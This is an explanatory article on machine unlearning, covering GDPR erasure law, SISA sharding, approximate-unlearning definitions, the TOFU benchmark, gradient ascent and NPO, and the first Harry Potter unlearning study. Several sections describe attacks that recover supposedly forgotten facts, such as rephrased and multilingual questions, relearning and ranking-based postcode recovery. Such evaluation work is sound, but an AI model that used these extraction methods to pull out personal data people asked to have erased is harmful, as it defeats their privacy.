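# Machine unlearning beyond privacy: copyrighted works and hazardous knowledge

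## What unlearning was built for: deleting personal data from a trained model

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the effects of chosen data from a trained machine-learning model without rebuilding the model. A model consists of many numbers, called parameters, which a training program adjusts step by step until the model's outputs fit the examples in a training set. The term "machine unlearning" dates from 2015, and most of the early research dealt with requests from people who wanted their data removed from a model it had helped to train. Researchers have since applied the name and many of the methods to copyrighted books, artistic styles and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They still take their vocabulary and their idea of success from the privacy work.

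### Article 17 and the model's parameters

The legal push came from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Its Article 17, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2016), entitles a person, under certain conditions, to obtain "the erasure of personal data concerning him or her without undue delay". For example, the right applies when the data are no longer needed for the purpose they were collected for, or when the person withdraws consent and no other legal basis exists. Agencia Tributaria's *Right of deletion*, a Spanish tax-office page that restates the article, lists both grounds. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists the exceptions, including freedom of expression, legal obligations, public health, research and legal claims.

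A row in a customer database plainly falls under this. Regulators have disagreed about whether a model's parameters also do once the model has been trained on that row.

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024), from Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI), argues that a large language model stores no personal data, so the right to erasure does not apply to the model itself. Such a model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. It receives the name "Mia Müller" as the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training leaves only numerical relations between fragments, such as how often "ller" follows "Mü". According to the paper, none of these fragments or relations refers to a particular person. The right can still apply to the inputs and outputs of the chatbot built around the model. Denmark's regulator had reasoned similarly in 2023, comparing a model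 to a statistical report.

The argument that fragments of text refer to nobody is not convincing, because the same is true of the characters in a text file. The test should be whether the model can reproduce the whole sequence. HmbBfDI concedes that researchers have made models reproduce training data, but answers that such attacks take disproportionate skill, time and money. That argument is better, but it is an empirical claim that could hold for some models and not others.

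The European Data Protection Board, which keeps the national authorities consistent, treated it that way five months later. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) counts a model as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it directly or obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators have to judge this case by case. In a passage quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the board said that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) go further in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, arguing that all such models memorise some of their training data, so the GDPR continues to apply after training ends where that data is personal. Germany's federal regulator, BfDI (2025), also stated that language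 models can reproduce personal information verbatim, and opened a consultation on what to do about it.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a joint work of computer scientists and lawyers, describes the application of Article 17 to models as still very much up for debate, though machine-learning papers often treat it as settled. It also points out that a blunt reading of the article would require deleting the entire model. That is an existing legal remedy, but a model carries the data of thousands of people or more, and destroying it because one of them objects would be extreme. Unlearning was meant to offer an option between deleting the model and leaving the person's data in it.

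### Subtracting a record

The technical starting point is Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015). Cao and Yang were concerned with what they called the lineage of data: a service backs up a photo, re-encodes it, counts it in statistics and feeds it to a model, and deleting the original removes none of these copies or their effects. They proposed judging a forgetting system by its completeness (how often its predictions match those of a system retrained from scratch) and its timeliness (how much faster it is than retraining).

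Privacy was only one of their three reasons. They also wanted to undo attacks that plant doctored examples in a malware detector's training data, and to remove junk data. For example, a member of their lab lent a laptop to a friend who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and then kept getting news about the show on his phone even after he deleted the search. In all three cases, the operator can identify the records to remove, which turns out to matter more than the reason for removing them.

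Cao and Yang's method computes the model from sums over the training data instead of from the data directly. For example, if 1,000 training messages are labeled "spam" and 200 of those contain the word "invoice", a spam filter stores both counts and puts the probability of "invoice" in a spam message at 200/1,000, or 0.2. To forget one spam message containing the word, the operator subtracts one from each count and gets 199/999, about 0.1992. Retraining the filter on the remaining messages would give exactly the same number. In their test on a version of Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, forgetting a sample this way took just under a second, while retraining took 26 hours.

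Neural networks, including all large language models, have no such counts to subtract from. Training adjusts all the parameters slightly for each small random batch of examples, and the size and direction of each adjustment depend on the earlier ones. Cao and Yang proposed handling this kind of step-by-step training by removing the record's contribution from the finished model, then continuing to train on the remaining data until the model settles. But Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) objected in *Machine Unlearning* that for deep networks, which need a great many steps, the result diverges without limit from a model retrained without the record.

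An administrator can find a row in a database and delete it without changing the other rows. Deletion law developed with such databases in mind, and its tools "presume data sits in tidy rows", as Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026) put it in *Forget Me Not?*, a law review article. In a neural network, however, no parameter belongs to any one record, and nobody has an efficient way to compute how a single record affected the parameters. Inspecting the parameters after training doesn't reveal that effect either, because two training runs on identical data produce different parameters. The batches come in a different random order, and many different sets of parameters fit the data about equally well.

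### Retraining as the yardstick

Since nobody can locate a record in a trained model, researchers define deletion by comparing models. They divide the full training set $D$ into the forget set $S$, which the model should forget, and the retain set $D \setminus S$, whose effect on the model should stay. The retraining reference is the model that would have resulted from training on the retain set alone. An unlearning method succeeds to the extent that the model it produces resembles this reference.

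Because training is random, the reference is the distribution of models that retraining without the deleted data could produce. Exact unlearning produces models with that same distribution. The simplest exact method is to retrain, but retraining a large language model is often prohibitively expensive and would have to be repeated after the next deletion request.

Bourtoule and colleagues found a cheaper exact method, provided the operator plans for deletion before training. They called it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It works like this:

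1. The operator divides the training data at random into equal shards, with each record in exactly one shard.
2. On each shard the operator trains a separate model, which exchanges nothing with the others. The data of the shard come in slices: the model trains on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, and the operator saves a copy of the parameters before adding each new slice.
3. To classify something new, the system runs all the models and takes a vote.
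4. When a deletion request arrives, the operator finds the shard and slice that hold the record, goes back to the copy saved before that slice, and trains onward from there without the record.

The guarantee holds because only one model was trained on the record. The other models need no correction, and the affected model has been retrained in the ordinary way without the record.

With 20 equal shards, deleting one record means retraining on 5% of the data. Slicing the shards reduces retraining further, but by no more than a third on average, however thin the slices, because removing a record from the last slice takes little retraining while removing one from the first means retraining the whole shard.

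Many deletions are another story. A random deletion misses any given shard with probability 19/20. A hundred of them all miss it with probability $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, and over 20 shards that leaves $20 \times 0.006 \approx 0.12$ shards untouched on average. Nearly nine times in ten, no shard escapes at all. The same sum for other numbers of requests, if the operator handles them in one batch:

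| Random deletions | Shards untouched, on average (of 20) | Share of the data to retrain on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 5% |
| 10 | 12.0 | 40% |
| 20 | 7.2 | 64% |
| 60 | 0.9 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 99% |

This agrees with Bourtoule and colleagues' rule of thumb that sharding saves time only when there are fewer than three times as many requests as shards. Handling the hundred requests one by one, at 5% of a full training each, would add up to five full trainings. That is far less than retraining a hundred times, but five times as much as retraining once for all the requests.

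Their measurements also show that sharding can reduce accuracy. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, forgetting 8 records from a set of 250,000 shopping histories was 4.63 times faster than retraining, and forgetting 18 from a set of house-number images was 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, forgetting 39 photographs was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy (how often the correct category was among the model's top five guesses) fell by 19 points. Accuracy fell this much because each of the 20 models had only about 64 photographs per category to learn from. On another image task, starting from a model already trained on public data and sharding only the final stage of training reduced the accuracy loss to under one point, but the deletion guarantee then covers only the data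 used in that stage.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) confirms that a scheme like SISA is exact as long as the deletion requests do not depend on the published model. If people decide to withdraw their data because of what the model reveals, the proof fails. The paper recovers a guarantee by drawing the shards independently of one another.

SISA has to be set up before training, so it can't help with an ordinary large language model that has already been trained as one network on all the data. Going back to a copy saved before a certain page was added means redoing all the training that followed. Building a language model in shards from the start would also be unattractive, because the developer would have twenty weaker models, each trained on a twentieth of the text, and all of them would have to run for every fragment of every answer. A person's data is also rarely a single record.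 If someone's name appears on a hundred web pages scattered at random over the shards, deleting that one person's data is enough to produce the case in the last row of the table.

### Settling for close enough

Most work on large models therefore aims at approximate unlearning: take the finished model and change its parameters until it resembles the retraining reference. A common definition, which Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) restate in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, makes "resembles" precise with two small numbers, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Write $\mathcal{A}(D)$ for the model that training on $D$ produces, and $\mathcal{U}$ for the model after unlearning. The method is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

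$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{U} \in R] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[\mathcal{U} \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta$$

Under this definition, the chance of getting a model with any given property is nearly the same whether the developer retrains without the forget set or runs the unlearning method. The two probabilities must be within a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ of each other, plus a small allowance $\delta$. If 10% of retrained models would complete a certain sentence with a certain address, then with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, between about 9% and 11% of unlearned models would do so. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. When $\varepsilon = 5$, the factor is about 148, and the guarantee is close to worthless.

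The approximate definition borrows its form from differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single record can affect the result. Bourtoule and colleagues refused to count that as deletion because the limit is never zero, since a model can't learn from records that have no influence on it. Triantafillou and colleagues conclude instead that a model trained with differential privacy already meets the approximate definition for one record, so the developer can honour a request to delete that record without changing the model. For $k$ records the standard bound weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $k\varepsilon$, so with 50 deletions a respectable bound of 0.1 becomes 5, which is too weak to be useful.

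For language models, the inequalities are mostly an ideal. Bogen and colleagues note that nearly all the methods with a proof were made for models that sort things into fixed categories, and that these methods do not carry over directly to models that generate text. Checking the definition by experiment also takes a lot of computation, because it means comparing distributions, which requires many runs of both procedures.

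### What a deletion changes

Making a model resemble one retrained without the deleted data doesn't guarantee that its answers on that data will change. Suppose an image classifier's training set includes 1,000 photographs of cats, and a user withdraws three of them. Two show ordinary cats labelled "cat". The third shows a cat mislabelled "chair", an example from Triantafillou and colleagues. After a perfect deletion, the classifier still labels the first two "cat", because the other photographs taught it what cats look like. Only its answer on the third changes, probably from "chair" to "cat".

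The memorisation score, which Vitaly Feldman introduced in 2020, measures that difference. For a training example $x_i$ with label $y_i$ it is

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

that is, the chance that a model $f$ gives the example its label after training with the example, minus the chance after training without it. If those chances are 95% and 1% for the mislabelled cat, its score is 0.94. An ordinary cat might have 99% and 98%, and a score of 0.01. In this sense a model has memorised an example when it can reproduce it because it trained on it. For a language model, a similar comparison separates a private phone number, which no model would produce without having seen it, from a stock phrase that any model would complete.

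Deleting an unmemorised record should therefore change almost nothing, and a test that requires the model to fail on every forgotten example measures the wrong thing.

Removal frees a model's parameters of the influence of certain data, as retraining and SISA do. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely, whether or not the information is still in the parameters. For example, a filter that changes every "cat" answer to "unknown" suppresses that answer but leaves the classifier behind it unchanged. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) classifies much of what language-model papers call unlearning as suppression, including training that lowers the likelihood of chosen outputs and training that makes a model answer "I don't know".

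A developer can achieve removal without suppression, or suppression without removal. If a developer retrains without Mia Müller's blog but keeps the newspaper articles about her, the blog is perfectly removed, but the model can still talk about her. A filter on her name would stop that without removing anything from the model. If Hamburg is right that erasure concerns only inputs and outputs, suppression may be all that a person can demand of a language model. Under the EDPB test, a filter helps only if people cannot get around it with means reasonably likely to be used. Because that test depends on what someone could extract, even a model identical to the retraining reference could fail it if other documents in the retain set contain the same facts.

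The remaining distinction is how far the forgetting should reach. Suppose the operator of the classifier wants it to stop recognising cats altogether, and supplies the two ordinary photographs as samples. The forget set $S$ still contains two photographs, but the target is now a model that never saw any cat, so the reference is training without $S^{\text{full}}$, the set of all 1,000 cat photographs. This is concept removal. The earlier task, removing only the influence of the listed examples, is record deletion. The two coincide only when the forget set contains every example of the concept. Triantafillou and colleagues formalised the difference, and researchers disagree about whether one word should cover both.

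Given the same two photographs, record deletion should leave the classifier practically unchanged, while concept removal should change it a great deal. There is therefore no reason to expect a method that is good at record deletion to be good at concept removal. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods built for record deletion failed badly when the forget set contained only some of the corrupted data. Tests for record deletion are also unsuitable for checking concept removal. A standard privacy test measures how well someone can infer whether particular examples were in the training set, and it could show no trace of the two photographs even if the classifier still recognised every cat.

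In this toy case, counting the cats and training the reference model are easy. But when a language model is trained on a large part of the web, nobody can list every passage related to a concept. Some forget sets also consist of texts that may never have been in the training data.

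## Personal records in a language model

To judge whether a language model has forgotten someone, researchers need the retraining reference, a model retrained without that person's data, and nobody can afford to produce one for a large commercial model. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) by inventing the people to be forgotten. TOFU has since become a standard test of unlearning in language models. It simulates the case of a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants a model to forget the article.

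### Two hundred invented authors

Maini and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. In a trial run, most of the authors were born in the 1970s and wrote books with "echoes" or "whispers" in the title, so for the final version the researchers chose each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance. They then fine-tuned existing models on all 4,000 pairs, meaning they trained the models further on this small set of new examples. Fine-tuning raised the score of Meta's Llama-2-7B from 0.36 to 0.98 on a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap with the correct answers.

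The reference model takes little compute to produce because the facts enter only during fine-tuning. The researcher fine-tunes the original model again without the authors to be forgotten. The task has three versions, with 2, 10 or 20 authors to forget (1%, 5% or 10% of the total). Each forget set holds everything the model learned about its authors, so record deletion and concept removal amount to the same thing, and the unlearning method can also use the exact retain set. Real deletion requests rarely meet these conditions.

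The score can't simply count wrong answers, since a model that never saw the authors would guess some answers correctly. TOFU instead asks how strongly the model prefers the truth. For each question $q$ it computes a truth ratio,

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat{a}} P(\hat{a} \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

where $\tilde{a}$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer, the five $\hat{a}$ are wrong answers of the same form, and $|a|$ is an answer's length in text fragments. The exponent keeps long answers from looking improbable merely because they are long. One question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The correct answer is historical fiction, and one of the wrong ones is romance. If a model gives the correct answer a length-adjusted probability of 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.15 on average, the ratio is 0.25. A model that has never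 heard of her has little reason to prefer either, so its ratio should be nearer 1.

"Forget quality" then compares the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the reference. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The forget quality is the test's p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value near 1 means the test detects no difference. By the usual convention, a value below 0.05 means the two models are distinguishable.

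A high p-value is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because a test with few questions can miss large differences. Two forgotten authors give only 40 questions, and with 40 ratios from each model, the p-value drops below 0.05 only once the largest gap reaches 13 in 40, nearly a third. With 400 questions, a gap of about a tenth is enough. The result also depends heavily on whether the correct answer appears in its original wording or as a paraphrase, according to *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025).

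A second score, model utility, measures how well the model retains what it should still know after unlearning. It combines nine measurements on the retained authors, real authors and general facts, using a harmonic mean so that one very bad result sharply lowers the whole score.

The four methods that Maini and colleagues tried did badly. When Llama-2-7B had to forget two authors, forget quality never exceeded 0.01. With more authors to forget, some versions of the model reached a high forget quality, but by then they were unusable. One of them, asked about an author's literary plans, trailed off into "running running running". As one method made the model forget ten authors, the model's answers about the retained authors deteriorated sharply, those about real authors somewhat less, and those about general facts hardly at all.

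### Training in reverse

Three of those four methods rely on gradient ascent. A model with parameters $\theta$ gives the answer $y$ to the question $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Ordinary training lowers the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which makes the answer more likely. Gradient ascent applies the same procedure in reverse to the forget set, raising the loss to try to undo what training did.

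Training in reverse, or gradient ascent, has no end point. In ordinary training the loss cannot fall below zero, and the adjustments shrink as the model nears that limit. In reverse the loss can grow forever, and the adjustments don't shrink even as the probability of an answer falls from one in a thousand to one in a billion, a change no user would notice. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. When they used gradient ascent to make a model forget ten authors, its utility quickly fell to zero. Forget quality improved briefly and then fell too, because a model that writes gibberish doesn't resemble the reference model.

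Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts a method for training chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. A deletion request supplies a rejected answer but no preferred one, so they dropped the preferred half of the formula:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

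The average runs over the forget set. Confusingly, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ here is the model before unlearning, not the retraining reference, and $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. Writing $r$ for the fraction inside the brackets and differentiating gives the gradient-ascent adjustment multiplied by a weight:

$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

At the start, $r = 1$ and $w = 1$, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less likely, $w$ falls towards zero. The loss also can't fall below zero, because the logarithm of one plus a positive number is never negative.

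Suppose that the question about Carmen Montenegro turns on a single fragment, "Historical", to which the model gives probability 0.9 before unlearning. Each step changes the raw score behind that probability by an amount proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the current probability. NPO multiplies this by $w$. With $\beta = 1$:

| Probability of "Historical" | Push under gradient ascent | Push under NPO |
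|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (start) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.002 |

At a probability of 0.01 the answer is essentially forgotten, but gradient ascent pushes ten times as hard as at the start. The extra pushing ruins the model's answers about everyone else, because they depend on the same parameters. NPO has nearly stopped pushing by this point. With a smaller $\beta$ it slows down later. At $\beta = 0.1$ the push at 0.01 would still be 0.77, and as $\beta$ approaches zero NPO turns into gradient ascent. For a real answer of a dozen or more fragments, however, the probabilities multiply, so $r$ falls much faster than in this example.

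Zhang and colleagues prove for a simplified model that NPO approaches collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. Gradient ascent can lower the answer's log-probability by about the same amount at every step, so the total reduction grows in proportion to the number of steps. Under NPO each further reduction takes longer than the last, and the total grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of steps. NPO therefore delays collapse but doesn't prevent it. The delay was enough for a large improvement on TOFU. Earlier methods had struggled to forget a tenth of the data, and NPO, combined with ordinary training on the retain set, was the first to give reasonable results when half or more had to be forgotten.

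*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) points out that the loss does not specify what the model should answer instead. A variant called AltPO addresses this by rewarding plausible alternative answers, and another, SimNPO, simplifies the formula. RMU instead changes the model's internal representation of the forgotten text and is designed to leave its representation of everything else unchanged.

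### Asking the question another way

Forget quality depends on the probabilities a model assigns to prepared answers to plainly worded questions. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), by a group from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tests whether someone who tried to extract the facts could get them. Microsoft Research presented the results as *Forgotten, or just hidden?* in November 2026.

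Gupta and colleagues applied six unlearning methods to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that they had fine-tuned on TOFU. Two of the methods are suppression by design, because they leave the parameters unchanged and add something to the model's input, such as examples of wrong answers. These two also worked poorly on larger forget sets. When the number of forgotten authors rose from two to twenty, their forget quality fell from 0.405 to 0.006 and from 0.266 to 0.001. Gupta and colleagues therefore attacked only the four methods that change the parameters, using the 40 questions about two forgotten authors. An attacking model rephrased each question in eight styles and revised the attempts that failed. Another model scored how much of the correct answer was recovered on a scale from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

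| Method | Forget quality | Attempts that recovered the fact |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

Taken at face value, these results show a serious problem, because models that the standard test can barely distinguish from the reference reveal the facts they were meant to forget almost as often as a model that has forgotten nothing. The forget-quality column is also less informative than its three decimal places suggest. With 40 questions, a largest gap of 5 in 40 gives 0.919 and a gap of 6 in 40 gives 0.765, so NPO and RMU differ by one question.

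A more serious problem with the recovery column is that Gupta and colleagues report no recovery rate for the retraining reference, and there is good reason to think it would be far above zero. In one audited case, the correct answer was that an author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The unlearned model said they were an architect and a journalist, and the judge gave this answer 0.739, more than it gave another model for correctly naming the author's literary prize. The wrong answer repeats 11 of the 14 words in the correct one, but none of the informative ones. Gupta and colleagues defend the judge by showing that its scores correlate closely with word overlap (0.92), but word overlap also gives credit for repeated wording when the facts are wrong. Llama-2-7B already had an overlap of 0.36 in TOFU before it was trained on any of the authors.

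A human annotator disagreed with the judge in three of ten cases. The judge had counted two wrong answers as recoveries, and one correct answer had narrowly missed the threshold. RMU's figure looks especially unreliable because the judge's scores for its three audited answers ran from 0.189 to 0.214, close to the threshold, and the annotator found a partial leak in only one of them.

How bad the result is therefore depends on the reference's missing score. If the reference scored 70%, NPO would have achieved 84% of the possible reduction, but only 19% if it scored 10%. The paper does show that some facts survived. One model that had supposedly unlearned an author still named his prize, the Prix Goncourt, and another reproduced word for word a sentence about the influence of an author's parents. Nobody would guess either of these. The paper's lead example is weaker evidence, because the name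 Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti makes it easy to guess that the author was born in Kuwait City.

### Postcodes and insurance numbers

Guessing is much less of a problem with the kind of data that people often ask to have deleted. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people and gave each a year of birth, a blood type, a nine-digit social insurance number and a Canadian postcode. They phrased every question four ways, for a total of 6,400 question-answer pairs. A random guess has a one-in-eight chance of matching a blood type, but a postcode of three letters and three digits has up to 17.6 million possible values.

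They fine-tuned a model on these records and applied five unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO. They then acted as an auditor who has the model's parameters and knows which method the developer used. After gradient ascent combined with a penalty for changing the model's other answers, the model typically responded to direct questions with nonsense that contained no postcode, but the auditor could still recover up to 97% of the forgotten postcodes. Hu and colleagues found similar leaks after other methods.

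A model that had never seen a person's postcode would give the correct characters no special place in its ranking of letters and digits. Gradient ascent pushed them to the very bottom of that ranking, and this position identifies them. The unlearned model differs from the reference model because the method went too far, so applying it more strongly would not help. This is a clear failure of removal, and it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

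An ordinary chatbot user doesn't see the model's full ranking of characters, so the attack matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and for regulators who want to check a deletion. Hu and colleagues also found that rounding the parameters to fewer digits, an attack known from work on general knowledge, recovered little of the private data. They attribute the difference to the structure of the data, since one person's insurance number can't be inferred from another's or from a birthday, while facts about the world overlap and support each other. A method's results on either kind of data are therefore poor evidence of how it will perform on the other.

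### One language at a time

Gupta and colleagues also asked their 40 questions in German, French, Spanish, Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, without the adversarial rewording. Of the 1,116 answers, 33 (2.95%) overlapped enough with the correct answer to count as leaks. The rate was highest in German, at 10%, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

Low leak rates in other languages do not show that forgetting in English carries over to them. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU into four languages. Before any unlearning, a model that had learned the facts in English scored 93 out of 100 on English questions, but 15 in Russian, 14 in Chinese, 11 in German and 10 in Turkish. Most of the knowledge had never been accessible in those languages. The two papers use different models and scores, but a 10% leak in German could be nearly everything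 there was to leak. All four methods also had exactly the same 10% rate in German, which would be an odd coincidence if the rate measured what each had left behind.

Where the facts were accessible, the effect of unlearning depended greatly on the language used. Unlearning in English lowered the score for English questions by 90 points, while unlearning the same facts in German lowered it by only 17. Xiang and colleagues also found that most of the change happens in the later stages of the model's computation, where the model turns an internal representation into words of a particular language. A single adjustment to those internal representations while the model ran, with no further training, restored about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in one model and 90% in another.

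The largest survey of the problem covers 174 combinations of language and script. For *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) trained 103 models on invented facts and produced a reference for each, which supplies the comparison missing from the stress test. They measure residual access as

$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O}$$

where $p_{FT}$, $p_U$ and $p_O$ are the average probabilities of the correct answer in the fine-tuned model, the unlearned model and the reference. If these are 0.80, 0.20 and 0.05, then $R = 0.2$, and the method has removed 80% of what fine-tuning added. To compare methods fairly, they stopped each one as soon as it had removed about 95% in the language of unlearning.

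| Measure | SimNPO | Gradient difference | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed, same language | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Removed, question in another language | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Removed, question and answer in another language | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removed | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

Gradient difference is gradient ascent plus ordinary training on the retain set. Its result of 110.5% means that it made the correct answer less likely than in the reference, so it overshot here much as gradient ascent did with the postcodes.

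These figures fit the low leakage that Gupta and colleagues found. Fine-tuning raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.82 in the original language, 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and 0.09 when both the question and the answer were. The percentages in the table are shares of those gains, so when RMU leaves more than a third of the access in place for a foreign question and answer, the remaining gain is usually very small. But much more than the average remains in some languages, and the worst cases include Russian and Chinese as well as many small languages.

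A model can still recall an unlearned fact when the question is written in a different alphabet. In one test, the developer unlearned a fact using Hindi questions written in Latin letters. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001 for those questions, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the same questions in the usual Hindi script. Unlearning the fact in every language isn't a good solution, because Skow and colleagues found that this does more damage to the facts the model should keep. Their method uses a few languages chosen because their effect should spread furthest. Compared with a uniform choice of languages, it reduces the average access left in the other languages by 8 to 27%.

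### Questions of the same shape

The Hindi example suggests that unlearning is tied more to how a question is asked than to the fact itself. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, using a different method called the relearning test. The tester trains an unlearned model a little further and checks whether it recovers the forgotten material faster than a model that never had the material would learn it. In the benign version, the additional training data exclude the forgotten examples.

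Yoon, Hong and colleagues made Llama-2-7B forget ten TOFU authors and focused on questions that give an author's place and date of birth and ask for the full name. They then continued training the model on one of two harmless sets of questions. The first contained other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The second asked for full names with the same wording, but only for authors the model was supposed to remember.

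After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a small number of further training steps on the second set brought back names that the model had forgotten. Further training on the first set brought back none, even though its questions and answers contain those names. The pattern was the same for NPO and for a third method, SCRUB, which had suppressed the names soonest but after which all of them came back.

The second set didn't contain the missing names, so they must have remained in the model's parameters. A plausible explanation is that unlearning had mostly trained the model not to answer questions of that form with a name, and a few examples of answering them normally reversed that training. Measurements inside the model support this explanation, since training on the similarly worded questions changed the parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten answers would have.

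This diagnosis suggests first paraphrasing the forget set into many different sentence forms, so that learning to avoid one of them isn't enough. Yoon, Hong and colleagues report that this suppresses the return of the names, speeds up forgetting and does less harm to the model's utility. It is an easy precaution, but the experiments don't show that it makes the result equivalent to retraining.

### From invented authors to real people

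Recovering information from a model after unlearning does not always prove that the information survived. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) shows that some tests introduce so much new information that they re-teach the model what it had forgotten, and that results vary considerably between tasks. This objection barely applies to the two strongest results on personal data. Hu and colleagues recovered the postcodes without further training, and the names recovered in the relearning test were absent from the data used to retrain the model.

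TOFU could also err in the opposite direction, making unlearning methods look more effective than they are. Its facts are added in a short round of fine-tuning at the end, while models usually learn facts about real people during the main training run. Deeb and Roger found signs that tests on fine-tuned facts overestimate how well unlearning resists attempts to recover the information.

Real people also leave behind more information than a list of 20 questions can cover. In experiments with real encyclopaedia facts, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that a model could often infer an erased fact from related ones it still held, even with low confidence. This matters little for an insurance number, which nothing else in the model implies, but a good deal for someone's employer or illness if the model can still identify their colleagues or doctor.

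The usual utility scores also miss some of the damage to other knowledge. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards. In the worst case, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 98.7% of their test questions. A fixed set of questions about real authors and world facts, like TOFU's, can miss these losses entirely.

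## The Harry Potter books as a body of knowledge

Unlike facts about TOFU's invented authors, the characters and plot of a famous novel also appear outside the forget set, in reviews, encyclopaedia articles, fan sites and film listings. The first well-known attempt to make a language model forget copyrighted books faced this problem. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023), both at Microsoft, tried to remove J. K. Rowling's seven Harry Potter novels from Llama-2-7B-chat, a chatbot version of the Meta model used in TOFU.

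In "Who's Harry Potter? Approximate Unlearning in LLMs", Eldan and Russinovich said they aimed to approximate a model retrained without the books. They rejected gradient ascent because most words in a novel aren't specific to it. Suppose Harry introduces himself with "Hello. My name is Harry." Penalising the word "Harry" there would mostly damage the model's grasp of "my name is". Even where the answer does depend on the books, making one answer less likely can make another answer from the books more likely. The original model completes "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with either "Ron" or "Hermione" almost every time, so penalising "Ron" would just produce "Hermione".

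Eldan and Russinovich therefore wanted to replace each word of the books with the word that a model not trained on them would have predicted at that point. They called this replacement the generic prediction.

### Predicting like a model that never read the books

Training a copy of the model further on the books helps identify which words depend on them. The resulting "reinforced" model brings up Harry Potter with little prompting. Given only "His best friends were", it continues with Ron and Hermione. If a word's score rises during this extra training, the word is probably specific to the books.

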